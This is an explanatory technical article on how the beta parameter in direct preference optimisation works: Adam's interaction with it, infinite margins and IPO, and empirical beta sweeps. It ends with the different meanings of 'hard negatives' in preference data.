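This explains a contradiction in the literature. *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) associates low values of beta with aggressive updates and high values with conservative ones. *SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) associates larger values with stronger updates, and smaller values with softer updates and "tighter anchoring to the reference distribution". *SP²DPO* is right about the size of the first gradient, and *β-DPO* is right about how far the policy eventually moves. A small first gradient delays the policy's departure from the reference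 model but doesn't limit how far it goes, so it doesn't anchor the policy.

The two methods reflect this disagreement. Both raise beta for pairs whose responses differ greatly, but one team does so to enforce those preferences more strongly and the other to be more cautious about them.

In practice the slow start mostly disappears, because developers usually train language models with Adam or a similar optimiser. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If every gradient is ten times smaller, so are the numerator and the denominator, and the step stays the same size. On the first step, each weight moves by almost exactly the learning rate, whatever the beta. The cancellation is not perfect, because Adam adds a small constant to the denominator and many training runs cap the size of the gradient.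 Still, Wu and colleagues' description fits an ordinary DPO run better.

Adam rescales only the combined gradient, so it cannot cancel differences in weight between pairs. Suppose that one pair has reached a gap of 5 nats and another a gap of 50. At a beta of 0.1, the first pair has 56 times the weight of the second, but at a beta of 0.01 it has only 1.3 times the weight. With a low beta, pairs that the policy has already separated by a wide gap therefore continue to shape the updates almost as much as the rest. If the weights of all pairs shrink together, Adam partly compensates by scaling up the gradients.

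Unlike beta, the learning rate scales every step by the same factor, whatever gaps the pairs have reached, and leaves their relative weights unchanged. Similarly, He and colleagues prove that multiplying a pair's loss by a constant cannot reproduce the effect of changing that pair's beta. To make a beta of 0.1 behave like a beta of 1, the multiplier would have to be 10 at a gap of zero and about 0.002 at a gap of 10 nats.

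Beta has little influence on a run that ends before the gaps have grown. At a gap of 1 nat, the weight is 0.475 at a beta of 0.1 and 0.498 at a beta of 0.01, so under Adam the two runs would be almost identical up to that point. Too low a learning rate can keep the gaps this small. Stephan and colleagues tried learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴ and found that below 10⁻⁵ their models never followed the feedback well enough, even after several passes through the data. They trained a small set of added weights, which usually calls for a higher learning rate than training the whole model. Someone who varies beta when the learning rate is too low could easily conclude that beta does not matter.

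### An infinite margin at any beta

The calculations of the ideal policy so far have assumed that no response is preferred to another 100% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) object in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that preference data often look certain, and that beta then no longer controls the ideal policy.

Suppose that everyone prefers A to B. The Bradley-Terry model gives this preference a probability of 1 only if A's reward exceeds B's by an infinite amount. The optimal policy then never writes B, whether beta is 0.01 or 100, because the KL penalty is finite. If the reference model writes A and B half the time each, a policy that only writes A has a KL divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, from it. Even at a beta of 100, the penalty is only about 69, while the difference in reward is infinite.

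People's preferences are rarely unanimous, but a dataset with one judgement per pair makes them all look unanimous. Collecting three judgements per pair only partly solves this, because if 80% of people prefer response A, all three judgements still agree 52% of the time. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) makes the same argument about datasets with two recorded responses per prompt, which is the usual format.

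Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed the problem on a toy case with three possible responses and no prompt. Their dataset compared each pair of responses once, with consistent results, and the policy consisted of three adjustable numbers. They trained it for 18,000 steps with Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, repeating each setting ten times. DPO put all the probability on the winning response at every beta they tried.

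Stephan and colleagues ran their own toy test with 100 possible responses and 100 million preference pairs, drawn from two overlapping distributions. The rewards they recovered were finite and matched the formula. They had an average of 10,000 pairs for every ordered combination of responses, so in nearly every comparison the labels favoured each response often enough to give a finite log-odds, whereas in the three-response test they always favoured the same one.

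Like the three-response test, language model datasets have one label per pair, but a language model may be trained on each pair only once. The test's policy was trained on each of its three pairs about 54,000 times, in batches of nine. The experiment shows convincingly where the minimum of the loss lies, but it gives little evidence of how close a normal run comes to that minimum.

In principle, RLHF has the same problem of infinite rewards. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the problem is less severe in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which therefore underfits the labels and gives moderate scores. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. Results in *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) offer some support for this argument. Training the policy to match an explicit reward model instead of the raw labels worked about as well as earlier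 direct methods when the preference data were unbiased, and significantly better than DPO when they were biased.

### IPO and its finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log-odds. They write a general objective that keeps the KL penalty but sets a response's reward to the average of Ψ(p), where p is the probability that it beats another response and Ψ is an increasing function. If Ψ is the log-odds and Bradley-Terry holds, the best policy is the same as for RLHF and DPO. Raising a win probability from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.4. The log-odds have no upper limit, so near-certain preferences can outweigh any penalty.

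Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses the probability itself, so that Ψ(p) = p. No response can then earn more than 1, and the KL penalty always counts for something. The resulting loss for one pair is

IPO loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

where h is the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, before any multiplication by beta. The loss is lowest at a gap of 1/(2β), which is 5 nats at a beta of 0.1, and it pulls larger gaps back towards that value.

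The next table compares the gaps that minimise the two losses at a beta of 0.1, for a pair with many recorded judgements.

| Share preferring the first response | DPO gap (nats) | IPO gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 4.1 | 1 |
| 80% | 14 | 3 |
| 95% | 29 | 4.5 |
| 100% | infinite | 5 |

With only one judgement per pair, both methods train the policy towards the bottom row. With IPO, beta again controls how far the best policy is from the reference model. If everyone prefers A and the reference model is equally likely to write either response, that policy writes A 99% of the time at a beta of 0.1, 62% at a beta of 1 and 51% at a beta of 10.

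The table also shows that the same beta has different effects in the two losses. A gap of 5 nats at a beta of 0.1 corresponds to a DPO margin of only 0.5, where the sigmoid weight is still 0.38. Anyone who switches from DPO to IPO without changing beta is asking for a much smaller departure from the reference model, so a fair comparison requires tuning beta separately for each loss.

A fixed target can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO adds a constant to the reference model's existing gap. In an earlier example, the reference model gave the rejected response a log-probability 15 nats higher than the chosen one's. At a beta of 0.1, IPO would reach zero loss with the rejected response still 10 nats ahead.

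IPO's theoretical advantage has not clearly improved results in practice. In Tang and colleagues' summarisation experiments, its squared loss did about as well as the sigmoid loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems and left language models to future work.

### Other ways to keep the margin finite

The simplest reply to the objection is to stop training early, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge is standard practice. The earlier table of steps shows why this helps. The label on its pair is certain, so the ideal gap is infinite at every beta, but at a beta of 1 the gap is only 9 nats after 10,000 steps and 14 after a million. Beta still affects how far the policy moves in a run of limited length. However, a value of beta has no fixed meaning outside the run it was chosen for.

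Label smoothing changes the target instead. The developer assumes that a fraction ε of the labels are wrong and trains on a mixture of both orders:

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

This loss is lowest when σ(m) = 1 − ε. With ε at 0.05, the best margin is 2.94, the same as for a 95% preference, and the gap at a beta of 0.1 is 29 nats. With ε at 0.2, the gap falls to 14 nats. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put the share of incorrect or ambiguous preferences at 20% to 40%, for both human and AI annotators, so values of this size are plausible. But the same ε applies to every pair, so a correct answer paired with gibberish gets the same label uncertainty and the same best margin as two nearly equal essays.

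A model may also be unable to fit every label separately. If 100 pairs look alike to the network and 80 of them favour the same kind of response, together they act like a single pair with an 80% preference, and the best margin is finite. Wills and colleagues assume a similar limit in their guarantees for finite datasets, which cover models whose scores are clipped to a fixed range and assume true preferences strictly between 0% and 100%. Standard DPO doesn't clip scores, and a large language model trained for many passes over the data can memorise individual pairs, so limited capacity does less to limit the margin the longer training lasts.

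### Responses outside the data

Even a finite margin does not guarantee that the policy as a whole stays near the reference model. DPO and IPO depend only on the responses recorded in the dataset. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) adds that the two methods limit how far the ratio between the probabilities of two responses moves, but not how far each probability moves.

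Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, which the reference model writes equally often, and the dataset compares only A and B. With a beta of 0.1, the IPO loss is zero when the gap between A and B is 5 nats, which makes A 148 times as likely as B. A policy can reach this gap by writing A 99% of the time, or by writing A 1.5% of the time, B 0.01% and C 98.5%, although the data contain no information about whether C is any good. The sigmoid loss is also the same for both policies, because they have the same margin.

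Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a similar example in their appendix. Their proof that IPO has a single best policy requires the data to cover every response the reference model could write. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives IPO's solution by also assuming that every response has some chance of entering the data. A real dataset contains only two responses to a prompt, and there are too many possible responses to record them all.

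*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that a policy can reach the lowest possible IPO loss while its KL divergence from the reference model is unbounded. The divergence can be infinite only if the reference model gives some response a probability of exactly zero, which a standard language model never does, but it can still be very large. If the reference model gives a response a log-probability of −200 and the policy generates it half the time, the KL divergence is about 99 nats.

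RLHF responds to this kind of drift because it computes its penalty on text the policy has just written. Once the policy begins to produce C, C appears in the samples and the penalty rises. DPO never samples from the policy, so its loss does not penalise the policy for producing C.

Pan and colleagues prove that a gradient step on the DPO loss leaves the probability of a response missing from the data unchanged, assuming that training can adjust each response's log-ratio separately. In a network, however, all responses share the same weights, and any probability that a pair loses goes to other responses, so the probabilities of missing responses can still drift. The theorem is better read as showing that DPO gives no direct signal about missing responses, whether good or bad.

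A DPO model stays close to its starting point on everything else mostly because the learning rate is low and the run is short. Stephan and colleagues found that this was not enough when they wanted a model to follow feedback, such as leaving emojis out of emails to one's boss, without changing how it wrote anything else. With ordinary DPO, the better a model followed the feedback where it applied, the more its behaviour also changed elsewhere.

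To remedy this, they added a second loss that trained the policy to keep producing responses sampled from the original model, both for unrelated prompts and for prompts that only looked related. Both sets of prompts were necessary in their tuning runs. The full method followed feedback about as well as putting the feedback in the prompt, and reduced overgeneralisation by 30%. Beta was 0.1 for both this method and ordinary DPO, so the improvement came from adding data about the behaviour they wanted to preserve.

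## What happens when beta is varied

A lower beta lets the policy move further from the reference model. Whether this improves the model varies between experiments. Lower values have damaged translations, raised scores in mathematics and barely changed the accuracy of factual answers. The results are also hard to compare because researchers use the word "overfitting" for two different failures.

### Two kinds of overfitting

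In the first kind, which is familiar from the rest of machine learning, the policy's margins on its training pairs keep growing, but it gets no better at ranking pairs it has not seen. A developer can detect this by setting some preference pairs aside before training and tracking the policy's accuracy on them.

The loss is less useful for comparing runs with different betas, because a log-ratio gap of 10 nats at a beta of 0.1 gives the same loss as a gap of 100 nats at 0.01. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) found runs that had nearly identical loss curves but differed several-fold in KL divergence from the reference model.

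The second kind, over-optimisation, concerns the text the policy writes. As the policy moves away from the reference model, its responses first improve and then get worse. The developer cannot detect this from held-out pairs, because their responses are fixed. Instead, the developer has to sample new responses at several points in training, have a judge score them, and estimate the KL divergence by averaging the log-ratios of those samples.

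The judge should not be the same system that supplied the preferences, or it will share their flaws. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, solved this problem for reinforcement learning by using a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. They trained a second reward model on its labels, optimised the policy against the second model's scores, and used the gold standard to measure whether the responses had really improved. For DPO, an outside judge can serve as the gold standard.

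Over-optimisation may not show up in a policy's results on held-out preference pairs. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found little or no correlation between the quality of the summaries DPO models wrote and either their accuracy on preference pairs or their loss. A developer who chooses beta by held-out accuracy may therefore choose a model that writes badly.

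### Over-optimisation at low beta

In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues tried betas of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 when training models to write positive movie reviews. They used the runs to compare DPO with PPO, not to find the best beta. The sentiment classifier that produced the preferences also scored the results, so the scores could not show whether reviews had become more positive but worse in other respects.

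*Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that did use independent measures. The team trained BLOOMZ-mt, a multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters, to translate from Chinese to English. The model wrote eight translations of each sentence. The team ranked them with BLEURT, a neural network that scores translations, and used the ranking to form preference pairs. After one pass through the data, they measured the results with BLEURT and two other metrics: BLEU, which counts words and phrases shared with a human translation, and COMET, another neural network.

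| Beta | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 60.3 | 16.4 | 77.0 |
| 0.1 | 64.5 | 9.9 | 71.3 |
| 0.3 | 64.8 | 11.8 | 73.5 |
| 0.5 | 64.0 | 14.3 | 76.1 |
| 0.7 | 63.3 | 16.4 | 77.7 |
| 0.9 | 61.8 | 17.6 | 77.9 |

At a beta of 0.1, the metric used to set the preferences rose by 4.2 points, while BLEU fell by more than a third and COMET fell by 5.7 points. Yang and colleagues noticed that models with low betas tended to repeat themselves, which BLEU and COMET penalised heavily. They used a beta of 0.7 for most of their models. BLEU and COMET were both highest at 0.9, the largest value tried, so the best setting for those metrics may be higher.

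Ordinary overfitting does not explain this well. With beta at 0.7, the margins on held-out sentences rose throughout training, so the preferences the model had learned carried over to new pairs. Those preferences were an imperfect guide to good translation, and a lower beta let the model follow them further.

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues traced the rise and fall in more detail. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using seven betas and three losses (sigmoid, hinge and IPO). Every run lasted one epoch (a single pass through the data) at the same learning rate. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 new posts with the summaries in the dataset.

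Win rates rose with the KL divergence up to a point and then fell. A formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning described the pattern well:

win rate ≈ d × (a − b ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). It fitted with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence itself, but a quadratic in d did about as well, so the data support the hump more than this particular formula.

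In the most loosely constrained runs, quality peaked within the first quarter of the epoch, then declined as the KL divergence kept rising. With batches of 128 pairs, a quarter of an epoch is about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. Stopping after one epoch, a common precaution, would have been far too late for these runs.

The smallest model drifted furthest and began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model held up better. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation than the other two losses, and the largest IPO model showed little or none. This is some practical evidence in favour of IPO's finite target. However, IPO's lower KL divergence at a given beta is partly a matter of scale, since the same beta corresponds to a smaller gap in IPO than in DPO.

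Rafailov and colleagues also tested whether long summaries caused the decline in win rate. Penalising length changed the relationship between KL divergence and win rate but did not remove the decline. Win rates at first improved as the probability of the chosen responses fell, and dropped only after it had fallen further, so a fall in that probability was not in itself a warning sign.

In a toy experiment from the same paper, the researchers trained a small recurrent network on a single preference between two sequences of actions, with betas of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. At all three values, training tended to move a substantial share of the probability to sequences that were not in the data, which suggests that a higher beta cannot always prevent this shift. Repeated DPO runs at the same beta distributed the probability differently. A single pair is an extreme case, but the result fits the theory,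 in which the loss gives no direct signal about responses missing from the dataset.

### Tasks where a lower beta helped

A sweep in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026) points the other way. It used online DPO, in which the policy writes new responses during training and a reward model turns them into preference pairs. A separate gold-standard judge gave the results Elo ratings. The peak rating was 357 at a beta of 0.1 and 1,122 at 0.002, the smallest value in the sweep. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of that size means winning about 99% of comparisons. The ratings clearly tended to rise as beta fell, though not at every step.

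The approximate KL divergences at those two peaks were 0.061 and 0.887. With beta at 0.1, the policy had hardly moved, so that setting was probably too restrictive for a run of about 260 steps. Quality might still have fallen at an even lower beta or in a longer run. Online DPO also has a safeguard that the Reddit experiment lacked. If the policy drifts towards bad responses, they appear in the new pairs, and the reward model can label them as rejected. The best beta for online training may therefore be too low for a fixed dataset.

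In *Harnessing Negative Signals*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) varied beta on a fixed mathematics dataset. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had fine-tuned on correct solutions and trained it for one epoch on 53,000 pairs, each containing a correct and an incorrect solution by a stronger model. The table gives the Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, in their first comparison.

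| Beta | Learning rate | Peak accuracy | Rest of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ | 80.9% | Collapsed |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ | 80.3% | Stable |
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁸ | 78.3% | Stable |

In the run that collapsed, the probabilities of correct and incorrect solutions both dropped sharply, and accuracy fell with them. Xu and colleagues concluded that a higher beta makes training more stable but can limit peak accuracy.

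The three runs used different learning rates, chosen to make their first steps similar in size. The product of beta and the learning rate is the same in each run, which would equalise the steps under plain gradient descent. But the runs used AdamW, a variant of Adam, whose step size scales with the learning rate and hardly depends on beta. The run with a beta of 0.1 therefore probably took steps about a hundredth as large as those of the run with a beta of 0.001. It may not have learned much by the end of the epoch, which could explain both its lower peak and its stability.

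Their second comparison is fairer because they tried several learning rates for each of the two lower betas. The best rate for both was 2 × 10⁻⁷. The peak score was 82.3% at a beta of 0.001 and 81.2% at 0.01. This 1.1-point difference suggests that 0.001 is better but doesn't settle it, because each score is the best of many checkpoints and is based on four attempts per problem. When they retested the 0.001 model with 16 attempts per problem and different evaluation software, it scored 81.3%, with a standard error of 0.2. The sampling error with four attempts would be about twice as large. They did not report a similar comparison for the usual beta of 0.1.

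Xu and colleagues then removed beta altogether. As beta approaches zero, the sigmoid weight stays at 0.5 however wide the gap becomes, so every pair keeps its full influence. Their loss used this constant weighting, left out the reference model, and divided each log-probability by the response's length. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ the model reached 80.8% and then collapsed, but at 2 × 10⁻⁷ its best checkpoint scored 81.7% in the 16-attempt test, slightly above the best DPO model. Similar unweighted training had produced the summaries full of repeated "when" in 2023. Careful choice of learning rate and checkpoint can evidently replace much of the protection that beta provides.

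Staying close to the reference model may have no value for some tasks. In *DetectAnyLLM*, Fu, Guo and Li (2025) argue this about detecting machine-written text. An earlier detector used DPO to train a language model to give machine-written text a higher probability than human writing. Fu and colleagues object that DPO's implicit KL penalty makes the model preserve its abilities as a language model, when it only needs to tell the two kinds of text apart. They replaced DPO with a loss that has no reference model and directly sets the target detection score to zero for human text and a positive number for machine text. Their full system closed more than 70% of the gap between the earlier detector's performance and a perfect score. The new loss changed much more than the penalty, so the gain cannot be attributed to weaker regularisation alone.

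### Sweeps where beta made little difference

Beta can also matter less than other choices. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied confident errors, defined as wrong answers to which the model gives an average probability per token of at least 95%. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for one epoch on 3,000 preference pairs and asked it 22,267 factual questions.

| Setting | Confident errors | Accuracy |
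|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.25% | 47.8% |
| Beta 0.2 | 7.16% | 47.4% |
| Beta 0.1 | 7.32% | 47.2% |
| Beta 0.05 | 7.64% | 46.8% |

The results in both columns got steadily worse as beta fell, but the changes were small. Confident errors rose by 106 between the highest and lowest beta, from 1,595 to 1,701. Some of that increase could be noise, since the paper reports both 1,630 and 1,641 errors for what appears to be the same setup at a beta of 0.1. Switching to a different preference dataset, with beta still at 0.1, added 88 errors, nearly as many as cutting beta to a quarter.

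Longer training had a much larger effect. With beta at 0.1, the model made 1,630 confident errors after one epoch and 2,409 after eight. By the tenth epoch, the number had fallen to 2,137, but accuracy had also fallen, to 42.9%. This is what one would expect if most margins were still small after the first epoch's 187 updates, since beta has little influence until they grow.

Huang and colleagues also tried a version of DPO that stops rewarding a margin once it reaches a ceiling. With this version, the number of confident errors stayed between 1,591 and 1,599 at all three betas. The reason is not obvious, because the ceiling applies to the margin after it is multiplied by beta, so a lower beta should still allow a wider gap between the log-ratios.

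Beta also made little difference in a classification task. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) covers a small model that decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, with the correct label as the chosen response and the incorrect label as the rejected one. A beta of 0.2 worked best, but the differences were modest. The researchers had first tuned the learning rate with beta fixed at 0.2, then varied beta at the best learning rate. This favoured 0.2, because the other betas were tested at a learning rate chosen for 0.2.

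### Published values and their units

The next table lists values of beta that several projects used or settled on. The last column shows how far apart the two log-ratios must be for the margin to reach 1, which lowers the weight of a pair from 0.5 to 0.27.

| Project | Task | Beta | Gap at a margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Translation | 0.7 | 1.4 nats |
| *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* | Paraphrase detection | 0.2 | 5 nats |
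| Index SLM | General assistant | 0.1 | 10 nats |
| Huang and colleagues | Chat preferences | 0.1 | 10 nats |
| Xu and colleagues | Long mathematical solutions | 0.001 | 1,000 nats |
| Run on an earlier Olmo model | Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 0.2 nats per token |

Response length accounts for part of this range. The mathematical solutions could be up to 19,000 tokens long. If both solutions in a pair have 10,000 tokens and contribute equally, a gap of 1,000 nats corresponds to an average change of 0.05 nats in the log-probability of each token. For two 200-token chat responses, a gap of 10 nats corresponds to an average change of 0.025 nats per token. The average change per token therefore differs only by a factor of two, although the betas differ by a factor of 100. Translations of single sentences are short, which may be one reason they needed a much higher beta.

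Length-normalised losses build this adjustment into the formula. One of them is SimPO, which compares average log-probabilities per token and has no reference model:

loss = −log σ(β × [log π(y_c | x) / |y_c| − log π(y_r | x) / |y_r|] − γ)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response, and γ is a margin that the chosen response has to exceed. The standard beta multiplies nats, while this beta multiplies nats per token, so the two have different units.

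The earlier conversion for the Olmo run, which divides beta by the number of tokens, also works here if both responses have the same length. Xu and colleagues tried SimPO with betas of 2 and 10. For 10,000-token solutions, these correspond to DPO betas of 0.0002 and 0.001, and their best DPO run used 0.001. Both SimPO runs eventually collapsed. The run with the higher beta collapsed later and had a slightly lower peak, but it also had a lower learning rate.

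The conversion covers only the scale of beta, since SimPO differs from DPO in other ways too. When the two responses have different lengths, no single standard beta is equivalent to the length-normalised one. If the chosen response has 5,000 tokens and the rejected one 10,000, a length-normalised beta of 10 acts like a standard beta of 0.002 on the chosen response and 0.001 on the rejected one. A change of 1 nat in the chosen response's log-probability then counts twice as much as the same change in the rejected one's.

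### Fixed learning rates and training lengths

Most of these sweeps varied beta but kept the learning rate and number of epochs fixed, so they identify the best beta only for that schedule. Another beta might do as well or better with a learning rate chosen for it or a different stopping point.

Raising beta can move the policy further from its starting point or keep it closer, depending on the range tested. Kruzhilov found that, at a fixed learning rate, the policy barely moved at a very low beta, moved furthest at a middle value, and moved less at a high value. The earlier table for plain gradient descent shows the same pattern after 10,000 steps, with the widest gap at the middle beta. A sweep over only the lower or upper part of the range would therefore miss the change in direction.

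Like *SP²DPO*, *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) treats a larger beta as stronger pressure from the preferences. Comparing the results of its beta sweep with those of other papers requires checking how far each policy moved.

Kruzhilov proposes subtracting ln 2 from the DPO loss and dividing the result by beta. This keeps the same minimum as DPO but lets the developer set the two effects separately. The slope with respect to the log-ratio gap then starts at −0.5 for every beta, and beta affects only how quickly the loss flattens out. As beta approaches zero, the loss becomes a straight line, much like the one Xu and colleagues used. Since Adam already cancels most of the difference in step size, the change should matter most for other optimisers.

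A sweep is even harder to interpret when training length changes along with beta. *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) reports on an agent that looks up insurance policies for decisions on medical treatment. Its accuracy rose from 79.5% at a beta of 0.5 to 85.5% at 1 and 92% at 3, but training also increased from 500 epochs to 1,000 and then 2,000. The paper attributes the improvement to the stronger KL constraint, but it could come from the higher beta, the longer training or both.

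Trying every beta with every learning rate avoids these problems but requires many more runs. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) ran such a grid on models of several sizes from one family in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. The best learning rate changed with model size, and good settings for one dataset did not carry over to another. They recommend tuning for the particular model, dataset and evaluation. They also found that checkpoints from partway through training give an early indication of which settings are promising, without the compute needed for full runs.

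A developer can also use those checkpoints to isolate the effect of beta, by plotting each checkpoint's quality against its KL divergence, with one curve for each beta. If the curves coincide, beta mainly determines how far along the curve a run gets, and stopping a low-beta run earlier would produce much the same model as raising beta. If one curve is higher at the same KL divergence, that beta has an advantage that early stopping cannot reproduce.

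## What makes a rejected response hard

Many developers look for "hard negatives", meaning rejected responses that are difficult to tell apart from the chosen one. Papers on DPO use the term in four senses, and a response that is hard in one sense can be easy in another.

### Origins in contrastive learning and retrieval

The term "hard" was already common in contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent related items by similar vectors and unrelated items by dissimilar ones. For each item, the developer supplies a positive example, whose vector should end up close to the item's, and negative examples, whose vectors should end up further away. A negative picked at random is usually easy to tell apart from the item. If the item is a photograph of an oak, most other photographs look nothing like it, so the network learns little from them.

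In *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020) say that a useful negative must belong to a different class from the item, and that the network must currently place the two close together. For images, *Are all negatives created equal in contrastive instance discrimination?* (2020) reports that the hardest 5% of negatives were both necessary and sufficient for learning.

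Text retrieval uses the same idea. In *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval*, Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained a model to find relevant passages for a query. They used the model to search the whole collection, repeating the search as the model changed. The negatives were passages that the model ranked highly but nobody had marked as relevant. On a scale where 1 means a relevant passage always comes first, the model scored 0.330, compared with 0.280 for a model with the same preliminary training but random negatives.

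Robinson and colleagues' two conditions often conflict, because an item that the model places close may really be similar. In *RocketQA*, Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) checked the top-ranked passages that had not been marked as relevant for 100 questions and found that about 70% were relevant. Adding such passages as negatives lowered their model's score from 0.333 to 0.260. When a slower, more accurate model first removed the doubtful ones, the score rose to 0.364. Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026) write in *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* that researchers in the field spent years mainly on this problem of false negatives.

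In retrieval, the similarity between a query and a passage is the model's prediction, and it also shows which negatives are hard. DPO has no single number that serves both purposes. Which rejected responses count as hardest can change depending on whether we measure a judge's score, the implicit reward, the response's probability or its resemblance to the chosen response.

### Four senses of "hard"

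A rejected response can be hard because it is nearly as good as the chosen one. The reward gap measures this closeness as the difference between the scores that an outside judge gives the two responses. A developer can find such pairs by sampling several responses and pairing the best with a close runner-up instead of the worst. The LLM-jp-4 team instead excluded such pairs by requiring a gap of at least 2 points. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) describes discarding pairs with small gaps as common practice, but argues for keeping them.

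*Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025) applies a related rule to mathematics. An automatic checker scored about 600,000 model-written solutions for how wrong they were. Filters removed empty or nonsensical output and solutions that were completely off track. The remaining rejected solutions had a moderate wrongness score, between 0.3 and 0.7, and at least one marked flaw in structure or logic. This left about 10,000 pairs.

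A pair can also be hard because a model trained with DPO ranks it wrongly or only just correctly. The implicit margin measures this. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) use a DPO-trained model and its checkpoint from before DPO to compute the margin of every pair in a dataset. They then train a different model on roughly the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins.

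Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measure difficulty without a ready-made DPO model. They split the dataset in half, train a model on each half with DPO, and compute its loss on the other half. They do this three times and average the losses. For any one model, a high loss means a low margin, because the loss is −log σ(m). Qi and colleagues train on the hard pairs, while Gao, Li and colleagues discard them.

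Difficulty in this sense is fairly stable. For 300 test pairs, Gao and colleagues recorded the training step after which each pair's margin stayed above 0.4. The pairs reached this point in much the same order across 40 runs with four models.

In a third sense, a rejected response is hard if the policy is likely to write it. This likelihood is measured by the response's log-probability under the policy, usually averaged over its tokens. The simplest way to find likely responses is to sample them from the policy. For speech recognition, *From Oracle to Noisy Context* (2026) pairs the correct transcript of a recording with the model's own faulty transcript. A relative version of the measure subtracts the chosen response's log-probability from the rejected response's, both under the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* uses this difference before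 any DPO training to predict which pairs will be hard to learn.

A rejected response can be hard because it resembles the chosen one, either in its wording or in the vectors a network uses to represent it. Developers can measure the similarity by counting the words that differ or by comparing the vectors. To get a similar response, they can make small edits to the chosen one or search existing responses for the closest match.

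Resemblance is a poor guide to quality. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) gives the example of a statement that something should be legal. A standard text-embedding model gave it a similarity of 0.87 to a version reworded to say "illegal", but 0.82 to a differently worded statement of the same opinion. On 875 tests of this kind, one widely used model placed the agreeing statement closer only 6% of the time.

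### One prompt and five rejected answers

Suppose the prompt is "Why do we have seasons?" and the chosen answer is "Earth's axis is tilted, so the half leaning towards the Sun gets stronger light and longer days." Five candidates for the rejected answer are:

- **Subtle error:** "The seasons come from Earth's tilt. When it is summer in Europe, it is autumn in Australia." (It is winter there.)
- **Near-copy:** "Earth's axis is tilted, so the half leaning away from the Sun gets stronger light and longer days."
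- **The model's usual mistake:** "Earth is closer to the Sun in summer and further away in winter."
- **Gibberish:** "Tilted tilted Sun the days banana and and half."
- **Mislabelled good answer:** "Our planet spins at an angle. Over a year, each hemisphere in turn receives more direct sunshine for more hours."

The last column of the next table shows the share of the chosen answer's 16 different words that also appear in the rejected answer. The other figures are invented for a case in which a judge scores the chosen answer 8 out of 10.

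| Rejected answer | Reward gap | Implicit margin | Log-probability per token | Shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle error | 2 | 0.3 | −1.5 | 19% |
| Near-copy | 5 | 0.1 | −1.2 | 94% |
| Usual mistake | 6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 25% |
| Gibberish | 7 | 0.5 | −7.0 | 38% |
| Mislabelled good answer | −1 | −0.9 | −1.4 | 0% |

A different answer is hardest by each measure. The subtle error is the closest in quality to the chosen answer, among those the judge scores below it. The mislabelled answer has the lowest implicit margin, the usual mistake is the most likely under the policy, and the near-copy shares the most words with the chosen one.

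The gibberish is easy by most measures, but it shares the second-most words with the chosen response. Its implicit margin is also only slightly higher than the subtle error's, possibly because DPO training had little effect on the probability of such text.

### Hard pairs, wrong labels and ties

A low margin shows only that the model and the label disagree. In the table, the usual mistake and the mislabelled answer both have negative margins. Training against the usual mistake corrects the model, but training against the mislabelled answer makes it worse, because that answer is good.

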